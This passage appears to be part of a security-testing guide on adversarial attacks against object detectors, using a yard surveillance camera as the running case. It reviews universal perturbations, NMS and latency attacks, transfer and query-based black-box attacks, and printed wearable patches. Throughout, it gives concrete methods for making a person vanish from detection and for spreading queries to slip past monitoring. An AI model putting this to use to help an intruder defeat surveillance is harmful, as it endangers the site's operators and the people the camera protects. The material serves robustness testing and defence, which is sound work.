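Chow and colleagues computed the universal pattern by going through 12,800 training images 50 times. This took 8 hours for a small version of YOLOv3, but adding the finished pattern to an image took only 0.00136 seconds. Computing a separate perturbation for each image took 0.37 seconds, too slow for the yard's live video. The universal pattern is weaker (see the table above) because it can't adapt to where the objects are. Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need the model when adding the pattern. But they computed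 the pattern on the victim detector, so a test plan should list the attack as white-box.

Van Lier and colleagues used the TOG method to hide military and civilian vehicles from a YOLOv3 detector trained on infrared video. They computed a separate universal pattern for each budget:

| Largest change | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
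| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

At 4/255, mAP fell by a third while the detector still found as many vehicles as before, so reporting only mAP would have overstated the danger. The researchers chose 8/255 for their other tests because the pattern became easier to see from 9/255 up. They add that a trained operator might still notice it, and that its fine detail could enlarge compressed video files.

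A pattern computed only on vehicles 1,500 metres away also worked at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. It lowered mAP from 0.55 to 0.07 on average. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and shuffling the pattern's pixels left mAP at 0.46, so the arrangement of the pixels matters. The abstract gives a median reduction of over 95% for this test, but the reductions listed for the seven distances have a median of 90%.

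The pattern's effect depended heavily on the sensor. A pattern computed on daytime infrared video reduced mAP by 39% on night-time infrared and by 29% on visible light. A pattern computed on visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. A pattern that an attacker prepares from the yard camera's daytime visible-light video may therefore do little after the camera switches to infrared at night.

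In video, a fixed pattern also avoids the flicker that separate perturbations cause. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, computed one perturbation per clip against the two-stage detector Mask R-CNN. They wanted it to consist of a few broad patterns in the background instead of speckle on moving people. The objective was

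$$\min_\delta\;-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}L(x_b+\delta)+\sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1\|\delta^c\|_*+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\delta^c\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of frames and $\delta^c$ is the perturbation in one colour channel. Any such grid of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight. The nuclear norm $\|\delta^c\|_*$ adds up these weights, so a penalty on it leaves few patterns. The last term penalises the total size of the changes.

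The attack reduced the number of detected boxes to 6% of the original number on a set of surveillance videos and to 19% on footage of a crossroads. The best version of a competing method, which limited the nuclear norm inside PGD, reduced it to 63% and 34%, respectively. Because the ratio only counts boxes, it does not change if a false box replaces the box of a person the detector missed.

Jacob and colleagues computed each perturbation from the frames of the clip they attacked. Someone who attacks a live camera has only earlier footage, so a tester of the yard camera should compute the pattern on one night's video and measure its effect on another's. The method also assumes a fixed camera, which the yard has, and is sensitive to the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

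### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

Daedalus fills the output with false boxes by getting them past NMS. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that raises the scores of the candidates and lowers the overlap of every pair. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$L=\sum_i(1-s_i)+\mu\sum_{i<j}\text{IoU}(b_i,b_j),$$

where $\mu$ sets the balance between the two aims. Take two boxes 100 pixels square, one of them 20 pixels to the right of the other. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one. If both shrink to 20 pixels square around their own centres, they only touch, their IoU is zero and both survive. The attack needs at least a minute per image according to an evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite, so it suits stored images better than live video.

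Phantom Sponges floods NMS with false boxes to slow it down. The number of pairs to compare, at worst $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ boxes, rises steeply:

| Candidates above the threshold | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 |

A hundred times as many boxes need about ten thousand times as many comparisons. On a processor that makes a billion comparisons a second, 100 boxes would take 5 microseconds and 10,000 would take 50 milliseconds, half the time available for each frame from the yard camera. YOLO26 produces only 8,400 candidate boxes at 640 pixels, but at 1,280 pixels it produces 33,600, or about 564 million pairs.

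The actual processing time depends on the software. If NMS handles each class separately and the attack spreads 10,000 boxes evenly over 80 classes, only 620,000 pairs remain. Many programs also limit how many candidates enter NMS. A limit of 1,000 keeps the time short, but if 1,000 false candidates outrank the pedestrian, the software discards her before NMS starts. The latency attack then becomes a vanishing attack, which a tester who measures only processing time would miss.

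A detector without NMS has no such pairs to compare, but an attacker could try to push a real person off its limited list of outputs. On the one-to-one head of YOLO26, this would take 300 false boxes. A tracker that compares each of those 300 boxes with 300 from the previous frame would also have 90,000 pairs to check, compared with 25 for five people.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test Daedalus or Phantom Sponges. The operator therefore needs a separate latency test on the device that will run the detector, with the same head, thresholds and candidate limits as in service.

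### What one set of white-box tests showed

Nguyen and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions on 5,000 COCO images. The victim models were Faster R-CNN, with a clean mAP of 58.1%, and YOLOv3, with 52.8%. Each attack ran for ten iterations, and those without a visible patch had a perturbation limit of 10/255. The table shows the attacks that used only the victim model. The recomputed drop is the clean mAP minus the attacked mAP, divided by the clean mAP.

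| Attack | Faster R-CNN: mAP under attack | Drop, reported / recomputed | YOLOv3: mAP under attack | Drop, reported / recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 55.6% / 55.6% | 21.7 | 60.2% / 58.9% |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 30.8% / 30.8% | 32.1 | 39.2% / 39.2% |
| TOG, fabrication | 45.0 | 14.8% / 22.5% | 38.3 | 27.5% / 27.5% |
| EBAD | 45.1 | 22.4% / 22.4% | 41.2 | 22.0% / 22.0% |
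| DPAttack (patch) | 46.5 | 20.0% / 20.0% | 45.0 | 22.7% / 14.8% |
| DPatch (patch) | 54.4 | 6.4% / 6.4% | 50.7 | 4.0% / 4.0% |

Three of the reported drops don't match the mAP figures. The 14.8% for fabrication on Faster R-CNN results from comparing 45.0 with YOLOv3's clean score, so somebody probably used the wrong baseline. The error puts fabrication below EBAD and DPAttack, when it should be slightly above both. On YOLOv3, DPAttack appears stronger than EBAD by the reported drop but weaker by the recomputed one. The discrepancy for the untargeted attack is too small to matter.

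DPatch appears almost harmless in Nguyen and colleagues' test because they ran it for only ten iterations. They note that its developers used between 1,000 and 20,000, but elsewhere they give the original maximum as 200,000. The attack also depends on the patch's position and works better when the patch is on top of objects.

They defend the limit of ten as more realistic because repeated queries could alert the operator. This makes sense for an online service but not for an insider with a copy of the weights. At the speed they measured, 20,000 iterations of DPatch would take about 2.5 hours on Faster R-CNN and 35 minutes on YOLOv3.

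The TOG figures probably understate the attack's strength too. Chow and colleagues used the vanishing attack to cut YOLOv3 from 54.9% to 0.5% in ten iterations, with a limit of about 8/255. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same attack a larger budget but only cut YOLOv3 from 52.8% to 32.1%. They had rewritten TOG for different software and warn that their results may differ from the originals. Zhou and colleagues, with a limit of 8/255, also found TOG much stronger on Faster R-CNN, leaving 8.9%. An assessor can cite the fall from 58.1% to 25.8% as proof that Faster R-CNN is vulnerable, but not as a measure of how vulnerable it is.

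### Signs of a failed test

If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack had too few iterations. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, untargeted TOG reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy to 48.3% after one iteration and 25.8% after ten, with no sign that it had stopped falling. A tester should keep doubling the number of iterations until the result stops changing. The steps must also be large enough for the attack to use the full pixel change allowed. With a step of 0.0001 and a limit of 0.031, a colour value needs at least 310 steps to reach the limit.

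Pre-processing can block the gradient. For example, if the product rounds the resized image to whole numbers before passing it to the network, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because rounding is flat between its jumps. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, and the detector appears perfectly robust. The tester can check for this by brightening part of the image by hand. If the loss changes even though the gradient is zero, the gradient is blocked. The usual fix is to compute the gradient as if rounding left values unchanged, but keep the real rounding when measuring the result.

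NMS can also hide part of the gradient. If the tester computes the loss only on the final boxes, the attack lowers the score of the best box on the intruder without targeting the duplicates that NMS has deleted, and one of them replaces it in the next round. Computing the loss on the candidates before NMS avoids this. Some software libraries return the loss only in training mode, in which certain layers behave differently, so the tester may be attacking a slightly different model from the one in service.

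If an attack gets weaker with more iterations, its loss may not match the metric used to evaluate it. EBAD, which is designed to make detectors mislabel objects, left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 44.0% after one iteration and 45.1% after ten. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the later iterations roughly halved the average size of the perturbation, and suggested that the method wasn't designed to lower mAP. The same problem affects comparisons between the TOG attacks, where the untargeted version lowered mAP most, but that doesn't show that it hid the most people.

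An attack should also do more damage when it has access to the model's weights. In a smaller test on 500 images, Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD lowered DETR's mAP by 8.0%, and they conclude that DETR is relatively robust. But perturbations computed on RetinaNet, a different detector, lowered DETR's mAP by 8.8%, so EBAD probably isn't using DETR's weights well. NumbOD's 97% reduction on Deformable DETR, a close relative, also suggests that the small drop reflects a weak attack rather than a robust model.

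A simple final check is to run a vanishing attack without a budget. An attacker who may change every value by up to 255 steps can turn the image plain grey, so the attack should hide every object, and the test has a fault if it doesn't.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Many tools alter the 640 by 640 image just before it enters the network, but an attacker tampering with the yard's video may control only the full-size frames. The tester should include the shrinking step in the attack, save the altered frames in the camera's own format and run the complete product on the saved files.

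## Testing an attacker who cannot see inside the model

Most people who might want to defeat the yard camera don't have its detector's weights, so they can't compute the gradient that a white-box attack needs. They can instead compute the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that it transfers to the detector. If they can send images to the detector and see its outputs, they can also use those outputs to search for an attack. A visitor to the yard can use only the surrogate method, because the alarm gives just one result per crossing, but someone who uploads pictures to an online service that screens them with a detector can use either method.

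### Transfer from one or more surrogates

A transfer attack uses the same methods as a white-box attack but runs them on a different model, called the surrogate. It works when the surrogate and the target respond to the same image features. This is often the case, since many detectors share a backbone design and most public ones were trained on COCO. A pattern that weakens the edges and textures one detector uses to recognise a person may also weaken them for another. Other parts of the pattern exploit quirks of the surrogate's weights and have little effect on other models.

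Using several surrogates favours the shared part. Nguyen and colleagues give the objective as a weighted sum of the attack losses $L_m$ on $M$ surrogates:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(x+\delta,y),\qquad \alpha_m>0,\quad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1.$$

Suppose one change to the intruder's coat lowers the "person" score by 0.10 on surrogate A but raises it by 0.08 on surrogate B, and another change lowers it by 0.06 on both. An attacker who has only A picks the first change. An attacker who uses both models as an equally weighted ensemble picks the second, because it lowers the average score by 0.06 and the first lowers it by only 0.01. The second change is also more likely to work against a third model.

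CAA, a mislabelling attack, adds scene context to this objective. It changes the label of the chosen object and those of "helper" objects that usually appear with it, so that the false label fits its surroundings. EBAD, another mislabelling attack, adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ using the loss from a victim model. It computes a perturbation, sends the perturbed image to the victim and updates the weights based on the loss returned, repeating until the victim outputs the wrong label. Few real services return a loss, so Winter and colleagues class EBAD as grey-box.

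OSFD targets the surrogate's internal features instead of its final scores. It suppresses the features that matter most for each object and amplifies those around them, without aiming for a particular error. Different detectors' features are probably more alike than their final layers, which may be why OSFD transfers best of the three.

### Seven detectors and four attacks

Winter and colleagues trained seven detectors on COCO and attacked them on the VOC2007 test photographs. The table gives the percentage by which each attack lowered mean average precision (mAP) at an IoU of 0.5. A dagger marks results where the attacker had the tested detector's weights. CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, with its strength set to 10 or 30. EBAD used the same two detectors, with a limit of 30, and queried one of them.

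| Attack | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | FCOS (ResNet-50) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | DETR (ResNet-50) | Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | YOLOX (CSPNet) | DINO (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean mAP) | 75.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| CAA, strength 10 | 83.8 † | 17.7 | 89.0 † | 23.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| CAA, strength 30 | 92.1 † | 41.2 | 95.7 † | 54.7 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
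| EBAD, querying YOLOv3 | 74.5 † | 39.0 | 72.5 † | 53.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| EBAD, querying Faster R-CNN | 69.3 † | 36.0 | 67.1 † | 47.4 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 91.3 † | 92.6 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 70.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 † | 93.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| OSFD from Mask R-CNN | 67.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 99.4 † | 76.1 | 40.2 |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0 † | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 2.3 |

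OSFD lowered the mAP of six detectors by 67 to 99%, whichever surrogate it used, but lowered DINO's by only 15 to 40%. Winter and colleagues conclude that the attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors, and they state in their discussion that DINO lost at most 27.3% under OSFD. However, their results show a loss of 40.2% when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone. Swin-T was the only transformer backbone among the surrogates, and it is a smaller relative of the Swin-L transformer inside DINO. An attacker who picks a surrogate closer to DINO may therefore do considerably better than one who uses an old convolutional detector.

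Whether a detector uses a transformer also predicts the other results poorly. DETR is a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone, and OSFD reduced its accuracy by about 90%. Mask R-CNN was vulnerable to adversarial images computed on convolutional surrogates even though its Swin-T backbone is a transformer. YOLOX has no transformer, yet it was more robust to CAA and EBAD than Mask R-CNN was. DINO differs from the other detectors in several ways, including its large backbone and the highest clean accuracy, and the benchmark cannot show which of these differences made it more robust.

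The benchmark also lacks an attack designed only to make objects vanish, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. OSFD may hide a person, but it may also lower mAP by adding false boxes, which would set off the yard's alarm. A tester should run a feature attack like OSFD on a set of surrogates and count the people who disappear at the yard's own threshold.

### Transfer compared with random noise

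Some of a transferred attack's effect would occur with any noise of the same strength. Nguyen and colleagues report figures for both the attack and noise, using EBAD with a perturbation limit of 10/255. They first used each of seven detectors as both surrogate and victim, which gave 49 pairs, 42 of them with two different models. On 500 COCO images, the average loss of mAP over those 42 pairs was 7.1%. The largest loss, 19.1%, occurred when images computed on Faster R-CNN were tested on RetinaNet.

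In their larger test on 5,000 images, random noise with the same limit lowered the mAP of these seven detectors by 2.4 to 5.9%, or about 4% on average. The two tests used different sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that random noise could produce more than half of the average effect of images computed on a single surrogate. Images computed on DETR lowered the mAP of the language-guided detector GLIP by 3.0%, slightly less than noise did.

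A shared backbone helped the attacker only a little. Four of the seven detectors use ResNet-50, and they lost 9.9% on average to attacks built on surrogates that also use it, compared with 7.9% for the other surrogates. DETR showed no such difference. White-box results did not predict losses to surrogate attacks either. A small YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost the most to an attacker with its weights (43.4%) and the least to attacks built on the other surrogates (4.4% on average). An operator who chooses the detector with the best white-box results may therefore get one that is more vulnerable to an attacker who cannot see inside the model.

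Ensembles of surrogates did better. The larger test compared two (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) with four (those two plus FCOS and SSD), and EBAD queried RetinaNet in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues describe the targets as 26 unseen detectors, but their results table lists 23, including several used to compute the attack. The table below shows the percentage loss of mAP for six that were not used this way.

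| Unseen detector | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Four surrogates, small objects | Four surrogates, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
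| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

The last two columns average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the others use 0.5 alone. With two surrogates, the newer detectors (RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO) all lost less than 10%, but with four, one version of GLIP lost 13.6%. Nguyen and colleagues write that all of the newer detectors lost less than 10%, without noting this exception.

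With four surrogates, every detector except the larger YOLOv3, itself a surrogate, lost more on small objects than on large ones. "Small" means an area below 32 by 32 pixels, so a person by the far fence measuring 20 by 50 pixels counts as small. The noise figures aren't broken down by size, so they can't show how much of the extra loss on small objects is due to the attack. Any noise may affect small objects more. A tester of the yard camera should therefore run both the attack and the noise control at several distances and report each distance separately.

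### The same attack with very different results

Attacks can fail to transfer between two implementations of the same model. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, the white-box family that attacks the training loss, on two versions of YOLOv3. On the version in TOG's own code, the untargeted attack lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9. On the version in the software library MMDetection, mAP fell only from 75.8 to 59.5. The vanishing attack lowered mAP to 17.2 on the first version and 66.9 on the second. They attribute the gap to poor transfer and left TOG out of their benchmark for that reason. A visitor who knows only that the yard runs "a YOLOv3" may therefore know too little to use such an attack. OSFD, by contrast, worked across detectors with quite different designs.

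AFOG shows that an attack can fail even on the model it was computed on. It learns which regions of the image a transformer detector is most sensitive to and concentrates the changes there. With full access to DETR and changes limited to 30 per colour value, it reduced the detector's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2, a loss of 84%. But AFOG resizes each image before attacking it, and when Winter and colleagues resized the altered images to their original dimensions, DETR scored 66.6, a loss of 17%. The score of 13.2 applies to an attacker who can alter the image after the software has resized it. An attacker who can only submit a file of the original size should expect a score closer to 66.6.

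CAA gave conflicting results in the two benchmarks. With its strength set to 10, it lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 by 89% and 84% in tests by Winter and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues, who call the attack CAT, measured drops of 17% and 16% on the same two designs. Both teams had used those detectors as surrogates, but their photographs and perturbation budgets differed. In CAA the strength parameter limits the change at each step, while Nguyen and colleagues capped the total change at 10/255 and stopped after ten rounds. A report that gives only "CAA, 10" therefore doesn't show which limit was used.

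### What a failed transfer proves

The measured effect of a transferred attack depends on the surrogate as well as the target. With OSFD, DINO lost 15% of its mAP when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN and 40% when it was Mask R-CNN. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found the same dependence across 60 models that recognise faked media, using 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. Transfer rose with shared backbones and shared training data, but which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over mixed surrogates, could hide weaknesses that other surrogates exposed. Those models are not object detectors, but the results for DINO fit the pattern.

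Before treating a failed transfer as evidence of robustness, the tester should check four things:

- The attack works on its own surrogate, measured on saved files of the size and format that the attacker would deliver.
- It works on at least one other model that took no part in computing it.
- It does more harm than random noise of the same strength.
- The surrogates include close relatives of the target, such as the public model from which the vendor started, or a copy extracted through queries.

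If the attack passes the first three checks but still fails when built on models closely related to the target, an attacker who cannot see inside the target probably has a low chance of success. This result applies to attackers who use these methods and get no feedback from the target, but not to someone who steals its weights.

An attacker with one attempt and no way to rehearse can't tell which surrogate model will work, so the average success rate across plausible surrogates is a fair estimate of their chances. If the attacker has rehearsed on an identical camera, the tester should instead use the highest success rate, measured again on new images.

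With newer attacks, an attacker can use more suitable surrogate models. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes attacks on the attention step in a transformer detector's encoder, where each part of the image draws on the others. The attacks work on DETR and on DINO, which computes attention differently. An attacker without the target's weights would have to compute the attacks on a related model. The paper also reports that Nazeri and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer readily among variants of DETR but much less to Faster R-CNN. That would reverse the reassuring interpretation of the benchmark, since a transformer detector would be vulnerable to an attacker who has another one.

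There is less evidence on language-guided detectors, which take a text prompt along with the image and look for the objects the prompt names. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains that in Grounding DINO, the encoded text helps select the candidates that the decoder then refines. The attack in that paper plants a backdoor during tuning, so it has little bearing on an outsider attacking the finished model. The EBAD tests are more relevant. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the pair of surrogates, the accuracy loss of a small Grounding DINO rose from 5.8 to 8.0%. With four convolutional surrogates, the loss was 9.1%. These losses are small, but a stronger attack might do more damage. EBAD also had little effect on DETR in the same study, and OSFD later removed about 90% of DETR's mAP.

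### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the detector's scores can use them to estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one colour value, send the image and record how much the score changes. Repeating this for every colour value in a 640 by 640 image would take over 1.2 million queries, so practical attacks change many values at once.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) does this with random noise. For a patch with pixel values $\theta$, the attacker draws $M$ noise patterns $\epsilon_i$, adds each to the patch with strength $\sigma$, and records the reward $r$, which is the fall in the object's score. The estimated gradient is

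$$\hat g=\frac{1}{M\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

Suppose the detector's score for the person is 0.62. One noise pattern lowers it to 0.58 and another raises it to 0.64, so the attacker moves the patch towards the first pattern and away from the second. In practice, the attacker first subtracts the average reward from each pattern's reward, so that the patch moves away from patterns that did worse than average. The estimate is rough, but a patch 40 pixels square has only 4,800 colour values to adjust, far fewer than a whole image.

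This estimate fails when the interface returns only labels, because the rewards are then nearly always equal and the estimate is zero. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that label-only attacks on classifiers must therefore search close to the boundary where the label changes. An attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, move it towards the original until the model gives the right label again, and then search along that boundary for a smaller change. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacking a classifier this way can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. A detector can be harder to attack than a classifier, because several boxes on one object may each have to cross the boundary.

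### How many queries a patch needs

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a patch attack that needs only the detector's output boxes and scores. In each round, it chooses a place for the patch, favouring places that have worked before, and improves the patch using natural evolution strategies (NES). If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. An attack succeeds if the highest score for the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. It can therefore succeed by making the detector either label a boat as a cat or miss the boat entirely.

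The paper gives two sets of query counts. All the figures below except the success rate are medians.

| Detector | Success rate | Share of image covered | Queries, main results | Queries, patch-size comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 | 8 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 | 290 |

For the first two detectors, the larger count is 22 times the smaller, plus one (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079, and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177). The smaller figures are therefore almost certainly numbers of rounds, with 22 queries per round and one more query for the clean image. The figures for YOLOS, the transformer detector, don't fit this pattern. If 290 is also a number of rounds, the real median for YOLOS is about 6,400 queries, much higher than for the other two.

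The distinction matters to an operator who sets a limit on queries. A limit of 100 per user looks useless against an attack that needs 49, but it would stop most attacks that need 1,079. The distinction also affects the paper's comparison with an earlier patch attack by Lapid and colleagues, which used about 110,000 queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim an improvement of over three orders of magnitude based on the figure of 49, but with 1,079 the improvement is about a hundredfold. The earlier patch was also universal, meaning that the same patch was used on many images, while PatchBandit makes a new one for each image. After roughly 100 images, the universal patch would have needed fewer queries per image.

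Larger patches need fewer queries. A fixed patch 160 pixels square needed a median of 133 queries on YOLOv5, but it covered 14.8% of the image and succeeded less often (71.1%). Because the method prefers places on or near an object, such a patch may work partly by covering the object. A control with a plain patch would test this. The success rate for Faster R-CNN also needs checking. The paper reports that nearly 90% of trials on that detector succeeded, which requires a score drop of at least 0.25, but it also reports a drop of 0.075. The success rate and the reported drop can't both be right if "drop" means the same thing in the result and the success criterion.

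Some studies allow 5,000 to 100,000 queries, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed only ten. No single limit suits every system, so the tester should plot the attack's success rate against the number of queries and read off the rate at the limit the real service enforces. The count should include every image sent, including failed attempts and the extra images used to estimate gradients.

### Getting the image past compression, filters and people

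An image that fools the model during the search still has to work when the attacker delivers it. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether four score-based attacks survive JPEG compression and whether software or people can spot them. The attacks had to make an image classifier mistake cats for dogs, so the figures don't carry over to object detectors, but the same tests can be used on them.

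The ECLIPSE attack measures the effect of changing a sample of colour values, then blurs the results over neighbouring pixels, assuming that neighbours have similar gradients. It uses a surrogate model only to decide which part of the image to sample. The attack took a median of 8,125 queries, compared with 9,880 without the surrogate and 12,870 without the blurring.

| Attack | Kept its effect after JPEG compression | Recognition by software (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
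|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |

The Square Attack needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE, but both software and people spotted it easily. SimBA-DCT, which changes the image's frequency components, was the hardest for people to spot but rarely survived compression. An attack that needs few queries may therefore be useless to someone who has to upload a JPEG past a filter.

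Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded after compression in 89% of cases, but they counted every image whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3. The attack stops once the score passes 0.5, so an image could count as a success with a final score barely above 0.2. The 18.7% in the table, which counts only images that lost less than 0.05, is the safer figure. The researchers also halved the perturbation budget for the survey of 127 people, from 0.1 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the perturbations were fainter in the images people rated than in those used for the compression and filter tests. A tester should use the same image files for compression, the filter and the survey.

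An attacker who uses ECLIPSE typically sends the service thousands of nearly identical pictures of one cat, which leaves evidence of the attack even if the finished image shows none. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may need several accounts and a plan for spreading the requests. The tester should therefore run the search against the live service with its usual monitoring switched on, and record at which query, if any, somebody noticed the attack.

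## Testing with printed patches, clothing, signs and vehicle wraps

The visitor to the yard can't edit the camera's video, so the adversarial pattern has to be on something the camera films, such as a shirt, a bag or a vehicle. The printer, cloth, light and camera all change the pattern before it reaches the detector. A test that pastes the pattern into photographs leaves out most of these changes, so its result can differ greatly from what happens when somebody wears the printed version past a real camera.

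### What happens to a pattern on its way to the detector

An intruder 1.8 metres tall might wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square on the chest. The printer can't reproduce the brightest colours on the attacker's screen, and printing on cotton dulls the colours further. Glossy vinyl keeps the colours better but can reflect a lamp into the lens, which makes part of the pattern look white in the image.

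The patch then loses detail with distance. It is 13% of the intruder's height, so it is 24 pixels across when the intruder is 180 pixels tall in the image. By the far fence, where the intruder is only 50 pixels tall, the patch is less than 7 pixels across and has a total of about 44 pixels. Each pixel there covers 3.6 centimetres of cloth, so any finer detail blends together.

A flat patch also looks narrower from the side. Viewed 30 degrees off centre, it keeps 87% of its width, and at 60 degrees it keeps half. A camera mounted above the patch makes it look shorter too. The yard camera is five metres up, so if the patch is 1.3 metres above the ground and the intruder is four metres from the wall, the camera looks down at it at 43 degrees and it loses about a quarter of its height. On clothing, the pattern folds with every step, arms cross it, and a print on the chest disappears when the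 wearer turns round.

The camera sets the exposure and colour balance, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the video. Many security cameras switch to infrared at night, and two inks that look different in daylight can look the same in infrared.

A printed pattern may work ten metres from the camera but fail at the near and far ends of the yard. A fold that spoils the pattern for three frames in a row can be enough to set off the alarm.

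### Expectation over transformation, printability and smoothness

Attackers try to allow for these changes while they compute the pattern. A typical objective for a patch $p$ has three parts:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L^*\big(A(x,p,t)\big)\big]+\lambda_1L_{\text{nps}}(p)+\lambda_2L_{\text{tv}}(p).$$

The first part is expectation over transformation (EOT). $A(x,p,t)$ is photograph $x$ with the patch added under a random transformation $t$, such as a change in rotation, size or brightness. $L^*$ is the attack loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average over many photographs and transformations. Suppose pattern A lowers the "person" score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.70 from 30 degrees on either side, while pattern B lowers it to 0.30 from all three directions. The average scores are 0.48 for A and 0.30 for B, so EOT selects B, which stays below the yard's threshold of 0.40 from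 every direction. EOT optimizes the pattern only for the transformations in the sample, so if they include no folds, the attacker has no reason to expect the pattern to work on loose cloth.

The second part, the non-printability score (NPS), penalises colours that the printer can't produce. In one common form it is

$$L_{\text{nps}}(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{c\in C}\|p_i-c\|_2,$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$, $N$ the number of pixels and $C$ a list of printable colours. If the patch contains pure blue (0, 0, 1) and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), that pixel adds 0.37 to the sum. The list holds for one printer, ink and material, so a score from glossy paper means little for a cotton shirt.

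The third part, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use

$$L_{\text{tv}}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|+|p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}|\big).$$

A row of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8. Rearranged as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the row has a total variation of 0.6. The rearranged row has larger blocks, which are more likely to remain visible at a distance or in a blurred image.

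*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared these techniques by placing patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and moving a virtual camera around them. The patches were meant to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. Without EOT, they hardly worked except near the view they were computed for. Strong EOT considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which they worked, and almost all of the gain in angle came from geometric transformations. Optimising the patches only for blur, noise and compression gave success rates close to zero. Total variation helped slightly, and the printability score made no consistent difference.

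That last result is weak evidence about real prints, because the patches in the reconstructions were never printed. The evidence on smoothness is also mostly digital. When Zhu and colleagues left total variation out of their attack, it became weaker on Faster R-CNN, where mAP under attack rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, but mAP on the SSD detector stayed almost the same. They say leaving it out hurts robustness in the physical world, but they measured its effect only on digitally pasted patches.

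When a patch fails in a test, an assessor can quickly check whether the tester used expectation over transformation (EOT). If the tester computed the patch for one frontal view and it failed from the side, the result shows only that this patch was poorly prepared.

### From stop signs to wrapped cars

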